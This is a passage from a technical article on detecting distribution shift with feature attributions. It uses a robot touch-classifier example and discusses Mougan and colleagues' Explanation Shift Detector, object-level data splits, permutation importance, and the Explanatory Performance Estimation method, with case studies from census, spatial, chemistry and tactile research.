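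$$D = \max_t |F(t) - G(t)|, \qquad W = \int |F(t) - G(t)|\,dt.$$

The largest gap can't exceed 1, however far the attributions move, while the area keeps growing with the distance. The area is in the units of the score, as a difference of averages is, but movements in opposite directions don't cancel out in the area.

Mougan and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to show that attributions can reveal a change that feature-by-feature tests of the inputs miss. They trained gradient-boosted trees to predict the product of two independent, normally distributed features. In the new data, the features had a correlation of 0.2, but each kept its original distribution. With 50,000 samples from each dataset, the p-values for the two inputs were 0.33 and 0.60. (A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both samples came from the same distribution.) The p-values for the two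 features' attributions were 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁵³ and 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴⁸.

These p-values are tiny mainly because the samples are large. The standard large-sample formula implies that the largest gap was only about 8 percentage points. With 100 attributions on each side instead of 50,000, the same gap would give a p-value of about 0.5, so an engineer with a small collection of objects would almost certainly miss it.

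The attributions may also have provided no information beyond the predictions here. When a model computes the product of two independent features with mean zero, the Shapley value of each feature is exactly half the prediction. The boosted trees only approximate the product, but a test on their predictions should have found the same change.

With the linear touch classifier, whether a new correlation shifts each feature's attributions depends on the version of Shapley values. Relative to the training data, the attributions are 2·heat and 3·weight, so each keeps its distribution and a feature-by-feature test finds nothing. In their linear example, Mougan and colleagues do find a shift, because for the new data they use conditional Shapley values computed from the correlated distribution. For the touch classifier with a correlation of $\rho$, these give

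$$\phi_{\text{heat}} = 2\,\text{heat} + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\,(3\,\text{heat} - 2\,\text{weight}).$$

At a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of heat's attributions rises from 2 to 2.6, but only because the reference changes along with the data. If the engineer keeps the training reference, only the correlation between the two attributions changes, and detecting that requires a method that analyzes them together.

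### Training a second classifier to find the shift

The Explanation Shift Detector of Mougan and colleagues compares complete lists of attributions. It turns the question of whether two sets of attributions differ into a classification task:

1. Train the original classifier $f$ on the training data, as usual.
2. Compute attributions for familiar data that $f$ did not train on, and label each list of attributions 0. Using held-out data prevents overfitting from making the familiar attributions look special.
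3. Compute attributions for the new data in the same way, and label each list 1.
4. Train a second classifier $g$ on half of these lists to predict which dataset each came from.
5. Measure the AUC of $g$ on the other half.

The labels 0 and 1 only record which dataset an object came from, so the robot's engineer does not need to know what any new object is made of. The test statistic is the AUC, which is the probability that $g$ scores a randomly chosen new object higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. The AUC is about 0.5 if $g$ can't tell the two sets apart and 1 if it separates them perfectly. When $g$ is a logistic regression, it has a fixed coefficient for each attribution, and these coefficients show which features' attributions distinguish the new data.

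Suppose the touch classifier is given objects that are one standard deviation lighter on average but otherwise like the training objects. The attributions for weight fall by 3 on average, which is one standard deviation of those attributions. If they are normally distributed, the best possible detector of new objects has an AUC of about 0.76. The detector's coefficient for weight is negative, because new objects tend to have lower attributions for weight, and its coefficient for heat is close to zero.

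The AUC could be just as high even if the shift hardly mattered. If the touch classifier's coefficient for weight were 0.03 instead of 3, the same light objects would lower weight's attributions by only 0.03, which would change very few answers. But the standard deviation of those attributions would also be 0.03, so a detector that adjusts for the scale of each attribution would separate the two sets as well as before. The AUC measures how easy a shift is to detect, so the engineer still needs the difference between the average attributions to see how much the shift affects the scores.

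The same method can compare two groups within one dataset. Mougan Navarro's thesis uses it to check whether a model treats social groups equally. If a second classifier can predict a person's group from the attributions, the features contribute differently to the model's predictions for the two groups.

### Which changes produce an attribution shift

If the distribution of predictions changes while the reference stays fixed, the distribution of attributions must change too. This follows from the efficiency property, which says that the attributions for each input sum to its prediction minus the reference prediction.

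Attributions can also shift when the distribution of predictions stays the same. In the example where two features swap their ranges, 0 to 1 and 1 to 2, the attributions swap as well, but the predictions keep the same distribution. This distribution is triangular, running from 1 to 3 with its peak at 2, although Mougan and colleagues print it as uniform. The correct output is still the sum of the two features, so the model is exactly as accurate as before and the attribution shift does not indicate new errors.

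If attributions are interventional, they don't shift when a feature that the model ignores changes. Mougan and colleagues tested this by adding an irrelevant third feature to the product task and raising it by one standard deviation in the new data. The input distributions clearly differed, but the attributions and predictions did not. This is the main reason to monitor attributions in addition to inputs. A robot's log might include the time of day or a serial number, and a test on the inputs would raise an alarm every time one of them changed.

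A single model's attributions cannot reveal concept shift when the input distribution stays the same. With labels for the new data, one could train a second model and compare the two models' attributions on the same inputs. Mougan and colleagues did this with two targets, $x_1^2x_2$ and $x_1x_2^2$, plus a little noise. The two targets had indistinguishable distributions, and so did the two models' predictions, but the attributions differed. Without labels or further assumptions, no method can reliably predict how much a model's performance will fall on new data, and Mougan and colleagues say that theirs does not.

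### The detector against simpler tests

Mougan and colleagues compared the detector with seven other measures in two experiments. In the first, the model predicted $x_1x_2 + x_3$, and they gradually increased the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the new data from 0 to 1. In the second, the model predicted income from US census data, and they gradually increased the share of people in the new data who belonged to a social group absent from the training data. Group membership was not one of the model's features. The table shows the correlation between each measure and the size of the change.

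| Measure | Two features become correlated | Unseen group appears |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on inputs | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Classifier trained on inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on predictions | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Wasserstein distance between predictions | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Classifier trained on predictions | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Model uncertainty | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| NDCG of feature rankings | 0.52 | 0.81 |
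| Explanation Shift Detector | 0.99 | 0.98 |

(The figures for the unseen group are for gradient-boosted trees.)

In the first experiment, the detector performed best, but the Wasserstein distance between predictions was nearly as good. The detector's small advantage probably comes from $x_3$, which adds unrelated variation to the predictions but has its own separate attribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on inputs failed because it checks one feature at a time. The classifier trained on inputs may have done poorly more because of the type of classifier than because of the inputs. The detector was a logistic regression, and a logistic regression on the raw inputs can't detect a new correlation if the averages stay the same, but a more flexible classifier could.

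The unseen group is closer to the robot's unseen objects. On this group, the plain test on inputs did as well as the detector, since the difference between 0.99 and 0.98 is within the margin of error. An engineer might therefore not need attributions to tell whether the robot is handling unfamiliar objects. Attributions are useful for finding which unfamiliar properties affect the classifier's scores.

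NDCG, which is based on the order of the attributions, was the weakest measure of attribution shift in both experiments. When the income model was a logistic regression, NDCG's correlation with the unseen group's share was only 0.37. Mougan and colleagues found that it stopped responding once the group made up between 20% and 40% of the new data. In another test, they raised the averages of two features from 1 to 2. The distributions of the attributions changed but their order did not, so NDCG could not detect the change.

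A high correlation in the table means that a measure rises steadily with the size of the change. It does not show how small a change the measure can detect or how often it would raise a false alarm. The AUC also depends on the choice of original model and detector. In a further test with an unseen group, Mougan and colleagues tried 42 combinations of the two, and the AUC ranged from 0.52 to 0.625. Decision trees with only one or two levels showed almost no shift, presumably because they use so few features. No single threshold for a worrying AUC therefore applies to every case. A sensible baseline is the AUC that the same detector reaches when separating two samples of familiar data.

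The detector also works with other attribution methods, such as LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one input. In Mougan and colleagues' experiments, the detector found shifts about as well with LIME as with SHAP, but LIME took much longer to compute. LIME can also give quite different attributions for two nearly identical inputs. All of these experiments used tables of data, and Mougan and colleagues leave images and text as an open question.

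### From California to Puerto Rico

The most realistic experiment in the paper also uses US census data. Mougan and colleagues trained a model on 2014 data from California to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and applied it to 2018 data from California, five other states and Puerto Rico. As a baseline, they ran the detector on held-out Californians from 2014. The 2018 data from California was closest to this baseline and the data from Puerto Rico was furthest from it, so four years made less difference than a change of place.

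They repeated the comparison between California and Puerto Rico with interventional and conditional Shapley values, using a linear model and a linear detector. The two AUCs, both about 0.736, differed by only a millionth. They conclude that the choice between the two makes a negligible difference in practice, but linear models are a poor test of this. With a linear model, both kinds of Shapley value are weighted sums of the same inputs, so a linear detector can learn almost the same rule from either, which isn't guaranteed with a nonlinear model.

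To find out which features were responsible, they trained the detector 1,000 times on random samples from California and 1,000 times on samples from each of the other places, then measured how far each feature's coefficients moved. In Puerto Rico, place of birth moved the most, with a distance of 0.81, followed by occupation with 0.31. But place of birth also moved the most in Kansas, Hawaii and Minnesota, and its distance in Kansas was larger, at 1.1, so it can't be the whole reason Puerto Rico stood out.

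For a model that predicts whether people have a job, citizenship was the leading feature in Puerto Rico. Mougan and colleagues see such differences between tasks as evidence that the detector responds to what each model has learned as well as to the data. Part of the difference arises simply because the income model did not have citizenship as a feature and the employment model did not have place of birth.

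Place of birth resembles the object-specific cues from the touch example. Most people in Puerto Rico were born there, but few Californians were, so the income model had few examples from which to learn how this birthplace relates to income. It might have learned a pattern from those few people or treated Puerto Rico like some other birthplace. Its predictions could still be mostly right, but checking them would require the actual incomes of people in Puerto Rico.

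## Testing feature importance on held-out objects

Once the new objects are labeled, the engineer can measure loss-based importance on both new and familiar objects to find out whether the features behind an attribution shift helped or misled the classifier. If a feature lowers the error on familiar objects but raises it on unseen ones, the classifier has learned a cue that does not carry over. The comparison only works if the engineer splits the data so that none of the unseen objects appear in the training set.

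### Splitting by object

Most test sets come from a random split of the recordings, which can cause the same problem as identity confounding in medical data. With a random fifth of Erickson and colleagues' touches in the test set, each of the 72 objects has about 80 touches in the training set and 20 in the test set. An object weighs the same at every touch, so if the robot had also weighed the objects, a classifier could have memorised which material goes with each of the 72 weights. It would then label almost every test recording correctly, and weight would look like an excellent feature in any importance computed on that test set.

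The remedy is to hold out whole objects, so that no recording of a test object appears in training. The same applies to people, hospitals, chemical families and places. *Navigating Challenges in Spatial Machine Learning* (Nowosad, Bonannella and colleagues, 2026) explains that test locations near training locations are often similar enough to inflate a model's score, and describes splits that withhold entire locations or regions.

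A random split is sometimes the right choice. *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (2023) bases the choice on whether a model will be used inside or outside the area its training data cover. Inside that area, a random split may be enough if the training data are evenly spread. Likewise, new touches of the same 72 objects are the right test for a robot that will only handle those objects. Many uses fall in between. For these, Nowosad and colleagues point to methods that split the data so that the test cases are about as far from the training data as the cases the model will meet in use.

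### Permutation importance

The usual way to remove a feature's information is to shuffle it. The engineer puts the column of weights in random order, so that each recording gets the weight from another one, and measures how much worse the classifier does. *Interval Prediction of Annual Average Daily Traffic on Local Roads* (2025) gives the formula as

$$\mathrm{PFI}(X_j) = S(f, X, y) - S(f, X^{\pi_j}, y),$$

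where $S$ is the performance of model $f$ on inputs $X$ with labels $y$, and $X^{\pi_j}$ is the same data with feature $j$ shuffled. If $L$ is an error or another loss, where lower is better, the two terms trade places:

$$I_j = L(f, X^{\pi_j}, y) - L(f, X, y).$$

A positive value means the classifier did better with the feature's real values than with shuffled ones, and a negative value means it did worse. The classifier stays the same throughout.

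To compare seen and unseen objects, the engineer can proceed as follows:

1. Set aside all recordings of one object, $o$, and a few recordings of every other object.
2. Train the classifier on the remaining recordings.
3. Measure each feature's importance on the fresh recordings of the seen objects, $I_j^{\text{seen}}(o)$.
4. Measure it on the recordings of $o$, $I_j^{\text{new}}(o)$.
5. Take the difference, $D_j(o) = I_j^{\text{new}}(o) - I_j^{\text{seen}}(o)$.
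6. Repeat this for every object and average the differences.

In step 4, shuffling weight among the recordings of a single object changes nothing, because they all have the same weight. The replacement values therefore have to come from a pool of many objects, and step 3 should use the same pool so that the two importances are comparable.

The confidence interval has to reflect the number of objects rather than the number of recordings. Suppose the true differences vary between objects with standard deviation $\tau$, and single recordings of an object vary around its own difference with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $K$ independent objects and $m$ recordings of each, the variance of the average is

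$$\frac{\tau^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Km}.$$

More touches per object reduce only the second term. If nearly all the variation is between objects, an engineer who treats 7,200 touches of 72 objects as independent will get an interval about ten times too narrow, because each object counts 100 times. A bootstrap avoids this by resampling objects. The engineer draws 72 objects at random with replacement, averages their differences, repeats this a few thousand times, and reports the range of the middle 95% of the averages.

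Each round trains a new classifier, so the result describes the training method rather than the final classifier used in the robot. This matters for cues found in only one object. When the engineer leaves out the only Teflon-coated pan, that round's classifier cannot learn to associate Teflon with metal. Testing the final classifier requires objects that played no part in its training.

### The metal and plastic example

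The touch classifier described earlier computes its score as 2·heat + 3·weight. Suppose there are equal numbers of metal and plastic objects, and metal has a heat value of 1 and plastic −1. Among the seen objects, metal has a weight value of 1 and plastic −1. Among the unseen objects, such as aluminium cans and full water jugs, metal has a weight value of −1 and plastic 1.

The seen metal objects score 5 and the seen plastic objects score −5, so the error is 0. After shuffling, about half the metal objects have a plastic object's weight, and their score drops to 2 − 3 = −1. The plastic objects that get a metal object's weight rise to −2 + 3 = 1. The error rises to about 0.5, so the importance of weight is about +0.5.

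The unseen objects score −1 if they are metal and 1 if they are plastic, so the classifier gets every one wrong. Shuffling weight among the objects gives about half of them a weight that fits their material, and the classifier then gets those right. The error falls from 1 to about 0.5, so the importance of weight is about −0.5.

Heat has an importance of zero in both groups. With heat shuffled, the seen metal objects score 5 or 1, which are both positive and therefore correct, and the unseen metal objects score −1 or −5, which are both wrong. The 0–1 error changes only when a predicted class changes, and shuffling heat never changes one here because heat affects the score less than weight does.

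A graded loss also changes with the classifier's confidence. Nowosad and colleagues recommend the log-loss or the Brier score for models that output probabilities. If $p$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class, the log-loss is $-\ln p$, and for two classes the Brier score can be written as $(1-p)^2$. The table uses the touch classifier's score $s$ as the log-odds of metal, so the probability of metal is $1/(1+e^{-s})$.

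| Measure | Heat, seen | Heat, unseen | Weight, seen | Weight, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance, 0–1 error | 0 | 0 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Importance, log-loss | +0.15 | +1.85 | +0.65 | −0.65 |
| Importance, Brier score | +0.04 | +0.23 | +0.27 | −0.27 |

As with the flask and the can, absolute SHAP values don't reveal the errors. Both graded losses show that heat helps the classifier and that weight changes from helping it to harming it.

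The sizes of the importances call for more caution than their signs. Under the log-loss, heat seems twelve times as important on unseen objects as on seen ones, but its coefficient is 2 in both groups. The log-loss rises steeply when the classifier becomes more confident in a wrong answer but hardly falls when it becomes more confident in a right one, so the same change in score affects the loss more where the classifier is already wrong. The importances of single features also don't generally add up to the accuracy lost, so dividing the lost accuracy among the features requires another method.

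The balance of classes also affects the measured importance. If nine in ten objects were metal, most metal objects would receive another metal object's weight in the shuffle. The importance of weight would then be only +0.18 on seen objects and −0.18 on unseen ones, even though the classifier is the same.

*Variable importance measure for spatial machine learning models* (2024) proposes an alternative to permutation: setting a feature to different quantiles of its distribution and comparing the predictions. Moving weight from −1 to 1 adds 6 to the touch classifier's score for every object, seen or unseen. This measures how strongly the classifier relies on weight, but because it doesn't use the labels, it can't show whether that reliance makes the predictions more or less accurate.

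### New places and new lakes

Map coordinates play much the same role for a place as weight does for an object in the touch example. In *Importance of spatial predictor variable selection in machine learning applications*, Meyer, Reudenbach and colleagues (2019) trained random forests to recognise ten kinds of land cover, such as beech forest, grassland and road, in an aerial photograph of an area near Marburg, Germany. They outlined 364 patches by hand and used each of the roughly 185,000 pixels inside them as an example. The 16 features included the photograph's colours and quantities derived from them, elevation, slope, latitude and longitude.

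The random split put pixels from the same patch in both the training and test sets. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was above 0.99. When Meyer and colleagues then divided the area into 20 blocks and tested the model on each block after training it on the others, kappa dropped to 0.55.

The forests' built-in importance scores ranked longitude, latitude and elevation first. A random forest computes these scores by testing each tree on examples left out of its training. Here those examples were single pixels from patches whose other pixels were in the tree's training data, so the ranking reflects feature importance in familiar places.

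Meyer and colleagues next ran a forward selection, which starts with the best pair of features and keeps adding whichever feature improves the score most. When they scored candidates on a random split, it chose latitude, longitude, elevation and aspect (the direction a slope faces). The resulting model again had a kappa above 0.99 on familiar patches, but only 0.14 in new blocks. When they scored candidates on new blocks, it chose colour features and slope instead of the coordinates and elevation, and kappa in new blocks was 0.56.

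This is good evidence that location is a poor basis for classifying new places, but weaker evidence that it did much harm to the original model, because leaving it out raised kappa only from 0.55 to 0.56. The model that scored 0.14 relied on location but also had no colour information, and the experiment does not separate the two problems. The harm is easier to see on the maps, where the model with all 16 features drew a straight border between forest and grassland that does not exist in the photograph and labelled some low-lying fields as water. Meyer and colleagues did not shuffle features in the held-out blocks, which would have shown how each one affected a single trained model's predictions.

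They also tried recursive elimination, which discards the least important features first. They scored this procedure on new blocks, but it discarded nothing because it ranked the features using the training pixels, where the misleading ones ranked highest. Measuring accuracy on held-out objects is therefore not enough if the importances still come from familiar ones.

Schmid, Simmons and colleagues (2024) computed permutation importance under both kinds of split in *Website visits can predict angler presence using machine learning*. They predicted whether anyone would be fishing from a boat on a given lake and day, using 2,813 aerial observations of 187 lakes in Ontario. With all features, the best models were 82% accurate on new days at known lakes and 78% accurate at unknown lakes. The table shows how much accuracy fell when they shuffled a feature in the test data.

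| Feature | Known lakes | Unknown lakes |
|---|---|---|
| Recent visits to the lake's web page | 0.076 | 0.077 |
| Distance to an urban area | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| Shoreline length | 0.020 | 0.033 |
| Presence of walleye, a popular catch | 0.016 | 0.043 |

Web page visits were just as useful at lakes the model had never seen, so they do not seem to be a cue to particular lakes. The importance of walleye presence almost tripled at unseen lakes. This is more surprising, because walleye presence is a fixed property of a lake, as weight is of an object, and might be expected to matter most where the model can recognise the lake. A possible reason is that other fixed properties also identify a known lake, so the model loses little when one of them is shuffled. Some of the difference may also arise because the two columns come from different models, each trained on its own split.

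Predicting the number of boats was much harder. The best models explained 77% of the variation at known lakes and 21% at unknown ones. At known lakes, the most important features were distance to an urban area, shoreline length and local population size, which all stay the same between visits. The models may simply have learned how busy each lake usually is.

Schmid and colleagues instead attribute the failure to features and data with too little predictive power. Importances at unknown lakes could have helped decide between the two explanations. Clearly negative values would suggest that the features misled the model, and values near zero that they were uninformative. However, Schmid and colleagues computed importances only for models that scored above 0.7, which left out the boat counts at unknown lakes. This rule makes sense for finding useful predictors, but it excludes the cases where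 a spurious cue does the most damage. It would also have excluded the touch classifier on its unseen objects.

### Unseen compounds and materials

Chemists often want predictions about compounds nobody has tried, so they have good reason to hold out whole compounds when testing a model. In *Experimentally Grounded Machine Learning of Precursor-Surface-Reactant Chemistry in Atomic Layer Deposition*, Gu, Le and colleagues (2026) studied atomic layer deposition, which builds thin films on a substrate by exposing it to two gases in turn. They collected 560 published outcomes and trained a neural network to predict whether the first gas, the precursor, would stick to the substrate and whether a film would then grow. They kept all outcomes for a given precursor on the same side of each split between training and held-out data.

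SHAP values ranked temperature as the most important single feature. Gu and colleagues then used another form of loss-based importance, removing one input at a time and retraining the network, and got a very different result. The table shows the fall in balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) in percentage points.

| Input removed | Does the gas stick? | Does a film grow? |
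|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 4.0 | −0.5 |
| Precursor | 18.7 | 18.7 |
| Substrate | 35.0 | 23.9 |

The two rankings conflict mainly because temperature is one number, while each material enters the network as 64 numbers that share its importance. When Gu and colleagues added up the SHAP values for each material, temperature came last by that measure too. They consider the removal results the better guide to practical importance. Removal differs from permutation, though, because a retrained network can learn to make up for a missing input. The same substrates could also appear in training and testing, so the large effect of removing them is weak evidence about new substrates. Gu and colleagues averaged the SHAP values over all samples, so one cannot compare attributions for seen and unseen precursors.

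A further test left out one of the 76 precursors at a time. Balanced accuracy for sticking averaged 75.5%, but this measure is meaningless for 34 of the precursors because all their outcomes were the same. Among the other 42, it averaged 66.4%. The robot's engineer would have only one class for every held-out object, since an object is either metal or plastic. Log-loss and the Brier score would still work because they are defined for each recording.

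Zahariev, Pereyra and colleagues (2026), in *From Heuristics to Machine Learning*, predicted which of 1,215 rare-earth compounds would lose their magnetisation slowly. Accuracy was about 76% with ordinary splits. When they held out whole chemical families, accuracy ranged from 83% for one conventional group to 50.6% for a group with an unusual sandwich structure.

Whether the metal was dysprosium had the highest mean absolute SHAP value, at 0.95 against 0.33 for the next feature. This is partly because dysprosium's electrons favour this kind of magnetism and partly because researchers have studied the metal so heavily. The classifier seems to have relied on this feature too much. Of the compounds it wrongly classified as magnets, 84% contained dysprosium, and it missed every magnet made with ytterbium or gadolinium.

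Zahariev and colleagues also trained a model on dysprosium compounds alone. It was 76% accurate on other dysprosium compounds but averaged only 44% on other metals. Reliance on the metal's identity can't explain this drop, because all the training compounds had the same metal. They conclude that the rules for designing such magnets differ from metal to metal, which would be a concept shift. A simpler cause may also have contributed, since their figures imply that about 72% of the dysprosium compounds were magnets, compared with 30% of the rest. A model that had learned to predict magnets more often than not would therefore do badly on other metals even if the design rules were the same. Attributions computed separately for the held-out metals might have helped to distinguish these causes, but Zahariev and colleagues did not compute them.

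Studies of materials have the same gap. In *Inferring geometry and material properties from Mueller matrices with machine learning*, Doorenbos, Patty and colleagues (2025) identified 25 materials from how they change the polarization of light. Their random forest was about 81% accurate, and the diagonal entries of the measured matrix were the most important features. But they had only one sphere of each material, and they trained on its lower half and tested on its upper half. The importances therefore apply to new views of familiar objects, and the forest may partly have recognised individual spheres rather than their materials. In another experiment they left out entire materials, but they predicted which way a surface faced and reported no importances for the materials left out.

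A recent study of touch comes closest to the robot example. Hogendoorn (2026), in *Toward Reliable and Interpretable Tactile Material Classification*, used recordings of people's fingers resting on, pressing and sliding over surfaces from a collection of 50. The network classified seven types of material with 89.6% accuracy. According to integrated gradients, heat signals accounted for 39.9% of the total attribution on the test data and 40.2% on the validation data used during development. Hogendoorn split the recordings to preserve the proportions of the classes, but did not keep all recordings of a surface in the same split. The similar percentages therefore show that attributions were stable across new recordings of familiar surfaces, but not whether the network would rely on heat to the same degree for new surfaces. For metal, the network relied mostly on heat, which makes physical sense,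 but Hogendoorn did not test it on a metal surface it had never encountered.

### Few objects, correlated features and impossible combinations

Importances can differ so much between objects that an average over only a few is unreliable. *Building Matters* (2022) used permutation importance to study predictions of how comfortable people found the temperature in naturally ventilated school buildings. The importance of several features varied drastically from school to school, and one school had too few samples to include. If the differences $D_j(o)$ had a standard deviation of 0.4 between objects, the standard error of their average would be 0.05 with 72 objects but 0.18 with five. Bootstrapping five objects tends to understate that uncertainty.

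Correlated features can hide each other's importance, as they do with occlusion. The engineer can shuffle them together, in the same order, to measure what they contribute as a group. Gu and colleagues did something similar when they removed together all 64 numbers describing a material. Testing features as a group does not show which of them the classifier used.

Like interventional Shapley values, shuffling tests the classifier on combinations of feature values that may not exist. A pixel in the Marburg study could have the latitude of a hilltop and the elevation of a valley floor. In the touch example, though, shuffling weight among the seen objects produces light metal and heavy plastic, the same combinations that later appear on the unseen shelf. The error of 0.5 on shuffled data was therefore an early warning that the classifier would fail on them.

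An engineer could avoid impossible combinations by exchanging weights only between objects with similar heat flow. But all the seen objects with high heat flow are heavy and made of metal, so the exchange would leave every weight as it was. Weight would then have zero importance on the seen objects, even though the classifier relies on it more than on heat.

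## Tracing a loss of accuracy to particular features

Permutation importance can show that a feature harms the classifier on unseen objects. Several newer methods try to divide the lost accuracy among the features. They are easy to confuse with methods that find which inputs or attributions changed, but those methods can identify quite different features.

### A small case with three answers

Suppose the robot takes three metal objects from a cool kitchen to a warm workshop: the steel flask, the metal jug and a small food tin. The touch classifier still computes 2·heat + 3·weight. In the kitchen it classifies all three correctly, with scores of 5, 2 and 0.5.

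In the workshop, the robot's battery voltage drops by five standard deviations, but the classifier ignores voltage. People have filled the flask and the jug with water, which raises the weight value of each by 2. All three objects are warmer than before, which lowers their heat values by 0.5. The flask and the jug now score 10 and 7, but the tin scores −0.5, so the classifier calls it plastic.

| Feature | Average change in value | Average change in contribution | Errors caused |
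|---|---|---|---|
| Battery voltage | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight | +1.3 | +4 | 0 |
| Heat | −0.5 | −1 | 1 |

The drop in the tin's heat value caused the error, because the classifier would get the tin right again if that value went back up. A test on the inputs would have led the engineer to check the battery, since voltage changed most, and a comparison of attributions would have led them to check the water, since weight's contribution to the scores changed most.

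A model's predictions can change without the model becoming less accurate. *ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou et al., 2026) divides a change in a model's average prediction among changes in the make-up of the data. In one example, the share of tumours that a random forest predicted to be malignant was 25.3 percentage points lower among later breast cancer cases than among those from January 1989. Nearly all of this drop came from a larger share of samples with a low score for one property of the cell nucleus. The later patients may really have had fewer malignant tumours, in which case the forest need not have become less accurate.

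### What unlabeled data leave open

The last column of the table depends on knowing that the third object is still the metal tin. If it were a plastic cup with the same readings, "plastic" would be the right answer and heat would not have lowered accuracy.

More data of the same kind would not help. Take a simpler classifier that answers "metal" whenever the heat reading is high. In the kitchen, half the objects are metal, and 90% of metal objects and 30% of plastic ones give a high reading. The classifier is therefore wrong 20% of the time, and 60% of all readings are high. In a new place, 78% of readings are high, and nobody has labeled the objects. There are at least two possible reasons:

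- There may be more metal. If each material gives high readings as often as before, 80% of the objects must now be metal, and the error rate has fallen to 14%.
- The readings may have changed while their meaning stayed the same. If a high reading still indicates metal 75% of the time and a low one 12.5% of the time, the error rate has risen to 22%.

Both produce exactly the same unlabeled readings. The engineer can't tell whether accuracy rose or fell, let alone which feature was responsible.

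Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove more generally that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data can be determined only if the labeled old data, the unlabeled new inputs and the assumptions about the shift together allow only one relation between inputs and labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the similar point that more unlabeled inputs improve the estimate of the input distribution but cannot reveal how the labels depend on the inputs.

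Estimates of accuracy made without labels can still be good when their assumptions hold. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar examples below it equals the known error rate, then use the share of new examples below it as the estimated error. On image and text benchmarks, this was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. It works only if the classifier is less confident where it is wrong. The touch classifier would give a full plastic water jug with a heat value of −1 and a weight value of 3 a score of 7 and confidently label it "metal", so this method would count the wrong label as correct.

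### Explanatory Performance Estimation

Explanatory Performance Estimation, or XPE, assumes that the inputs changed but the labels did not. Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, had cases such as a dirty camera lens in mind, where a picture of a 4 remains a picture of a 4. The method requires the classifier, labeled familiar data and unlabeled new data:

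1. Pair each new input with a familiar one so that the total squared distance between partners is as small as possible. This is a form of optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost.
2. Give each new input the label of its partner, $\hat y$.
3. For a set of features $K$, build a mixed input that has the new values for $K$ and the partner's values for everything else, and compute the classifier's loss on it: $$v(K) = L\big(f(x^{\text{new}}_K,\, x^{\text{old}}_{\text{rest}}),\ \hat y\big).$$
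4. Compute Shapley values from $v$, as in ordinary SHAP.

Each feature gets a number, and the numbers add up to the estimated change in loss between the old input and the new one. In the workshop example, if each object is paired with the same object in the kitchen, all of the tin's error is attributed to heat.

If the label probabilities of partners differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and the loss never exceeds 1, the estimated average loss is within $2\varepsilon$ of the true one. This guarantee covers the total but not how it is divided among features. It also assumes that the pairing preserves labels, and the nearest partner may not be the right one.

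This is a serious problem for unseen objects, which have no earlier version to pair with. Suppose the familiar objects are a metal flask at (1, 1) and a plastic cup at (−1, −1), and the new ones are an aluminium can at (1, −1.2) and a full plastic jug at (−1, 1). The pairing with the smallest total distance matches the can with the cup and the jug with the flask. The can then gets the label "plastic" and the jug gets "metal", and the classifier predicts the same labels. XPE would attribute no loss to any feature, although both predictions are wrong.

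Decker and colleagues also propose a variant that needs no borrowed labels, which can be wrong. It replaces the loss with the classifier's uncertainty, measured as the entropy of its output probabilities, so it again misses mistakes the classifier makes confidently.

### Moving features back, or removing them

To test such explanations, Decker and colleagues introduced a measure called **shift-faithfulness**. If an explanation attributes most of the loss to certain features, moving those features back to their old values should restore most of the performance. The measure is a correlation over many random sets $K$ of the same size,

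$$\operatorname*{corr}_{K}\Big(\sum_{i \in K}\phi_i,\ \ L(f(x^{\text{new}}),y) - L(f(x^{\text{new}} \text{ with } K \text{ moved back}),y)\Big),$$

where $\phi_i$ is the share of the loss that the explanation assigns to feature $i$ and $y$ is the true label.

In their second test, they deleted the 5% of pixels with the highest values from each picture, trained a new network on the resulting pictures, and measured how much of the original gap in loss between clean and corrupted pictures remained. A score of 0 means the gap disappeared, and a score above 1 means it grew.

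They ran both tests on small images of digits, clothing, organs and chest X-rays, with eight kinds of corruption such as fog, spatter and zigzag lines. One baseline was the absolute difference between the ordinary SHAP values of the two partners, which is close to what engineers use when they treat an attribution shift as a warning.

| Images | Shift-faithfulness, XPE | Shift-faithfulness, SHAP difference | Gap left after removal, XPE | Gap left after removal, SHAP difference |
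|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.45 to 0.82 | 0.01 to 0.32 | 0.37 | 2.12 |
| Clothing | 0.58 to 0.82 | 0.00 to 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| Organs | 0.27 to 0.81 | 0.01 to 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.25 to 0.79 | −0.01 to 0.08 | 0.96 | 2.00 |

Most of the pixels with the largest attribution changes did not raise the loss. But the shift-faithfulness test favours XPE. The baseline ignores signs, so it can't distinguish a helpful change from a harmful one. XPE also computes its values by moving features between partners, which is nearly the same operation as the test. Shift-faithfulness is defined using the picture's true uncorrupted version, but according to the paper's appendix, the test used the estimated version, which is the same partner XPE uses.

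XPE did less well on the more independent test, which removes pixels and retrains the network. On chest X-rays, 96% of the gap remained. This test also evaluates a new network, which may rely on different pixels from the original, and Decker and colleagues give no score for removing pixels at random.

In one experiment, they trained a network to recognise spoken digits from recordings of men only, then tested it on new speakers in three groups: men, a mix of men and women, and women. As the share of women rose, XPE assigned more of the importance to the frequencies at which men's and women's voices typically differ in pitch, while the SHAP difference hardly changed. This fits the men-only training data, but it doesn't show that pitch caused the errors.

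In tests on tabular data, Decker and colleagues replaced a quarter of the values in one column with the column's mean and checked whether XPE's value for that column followed the actual change in loss. Across four datasets with two models each, the correlation was between 0.03 and 0.12 in seven cases and 0.43 in the eighth. These correlations were usually higher than the baselines' but too low to guide repairs.

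### Entropic Projection Alignment

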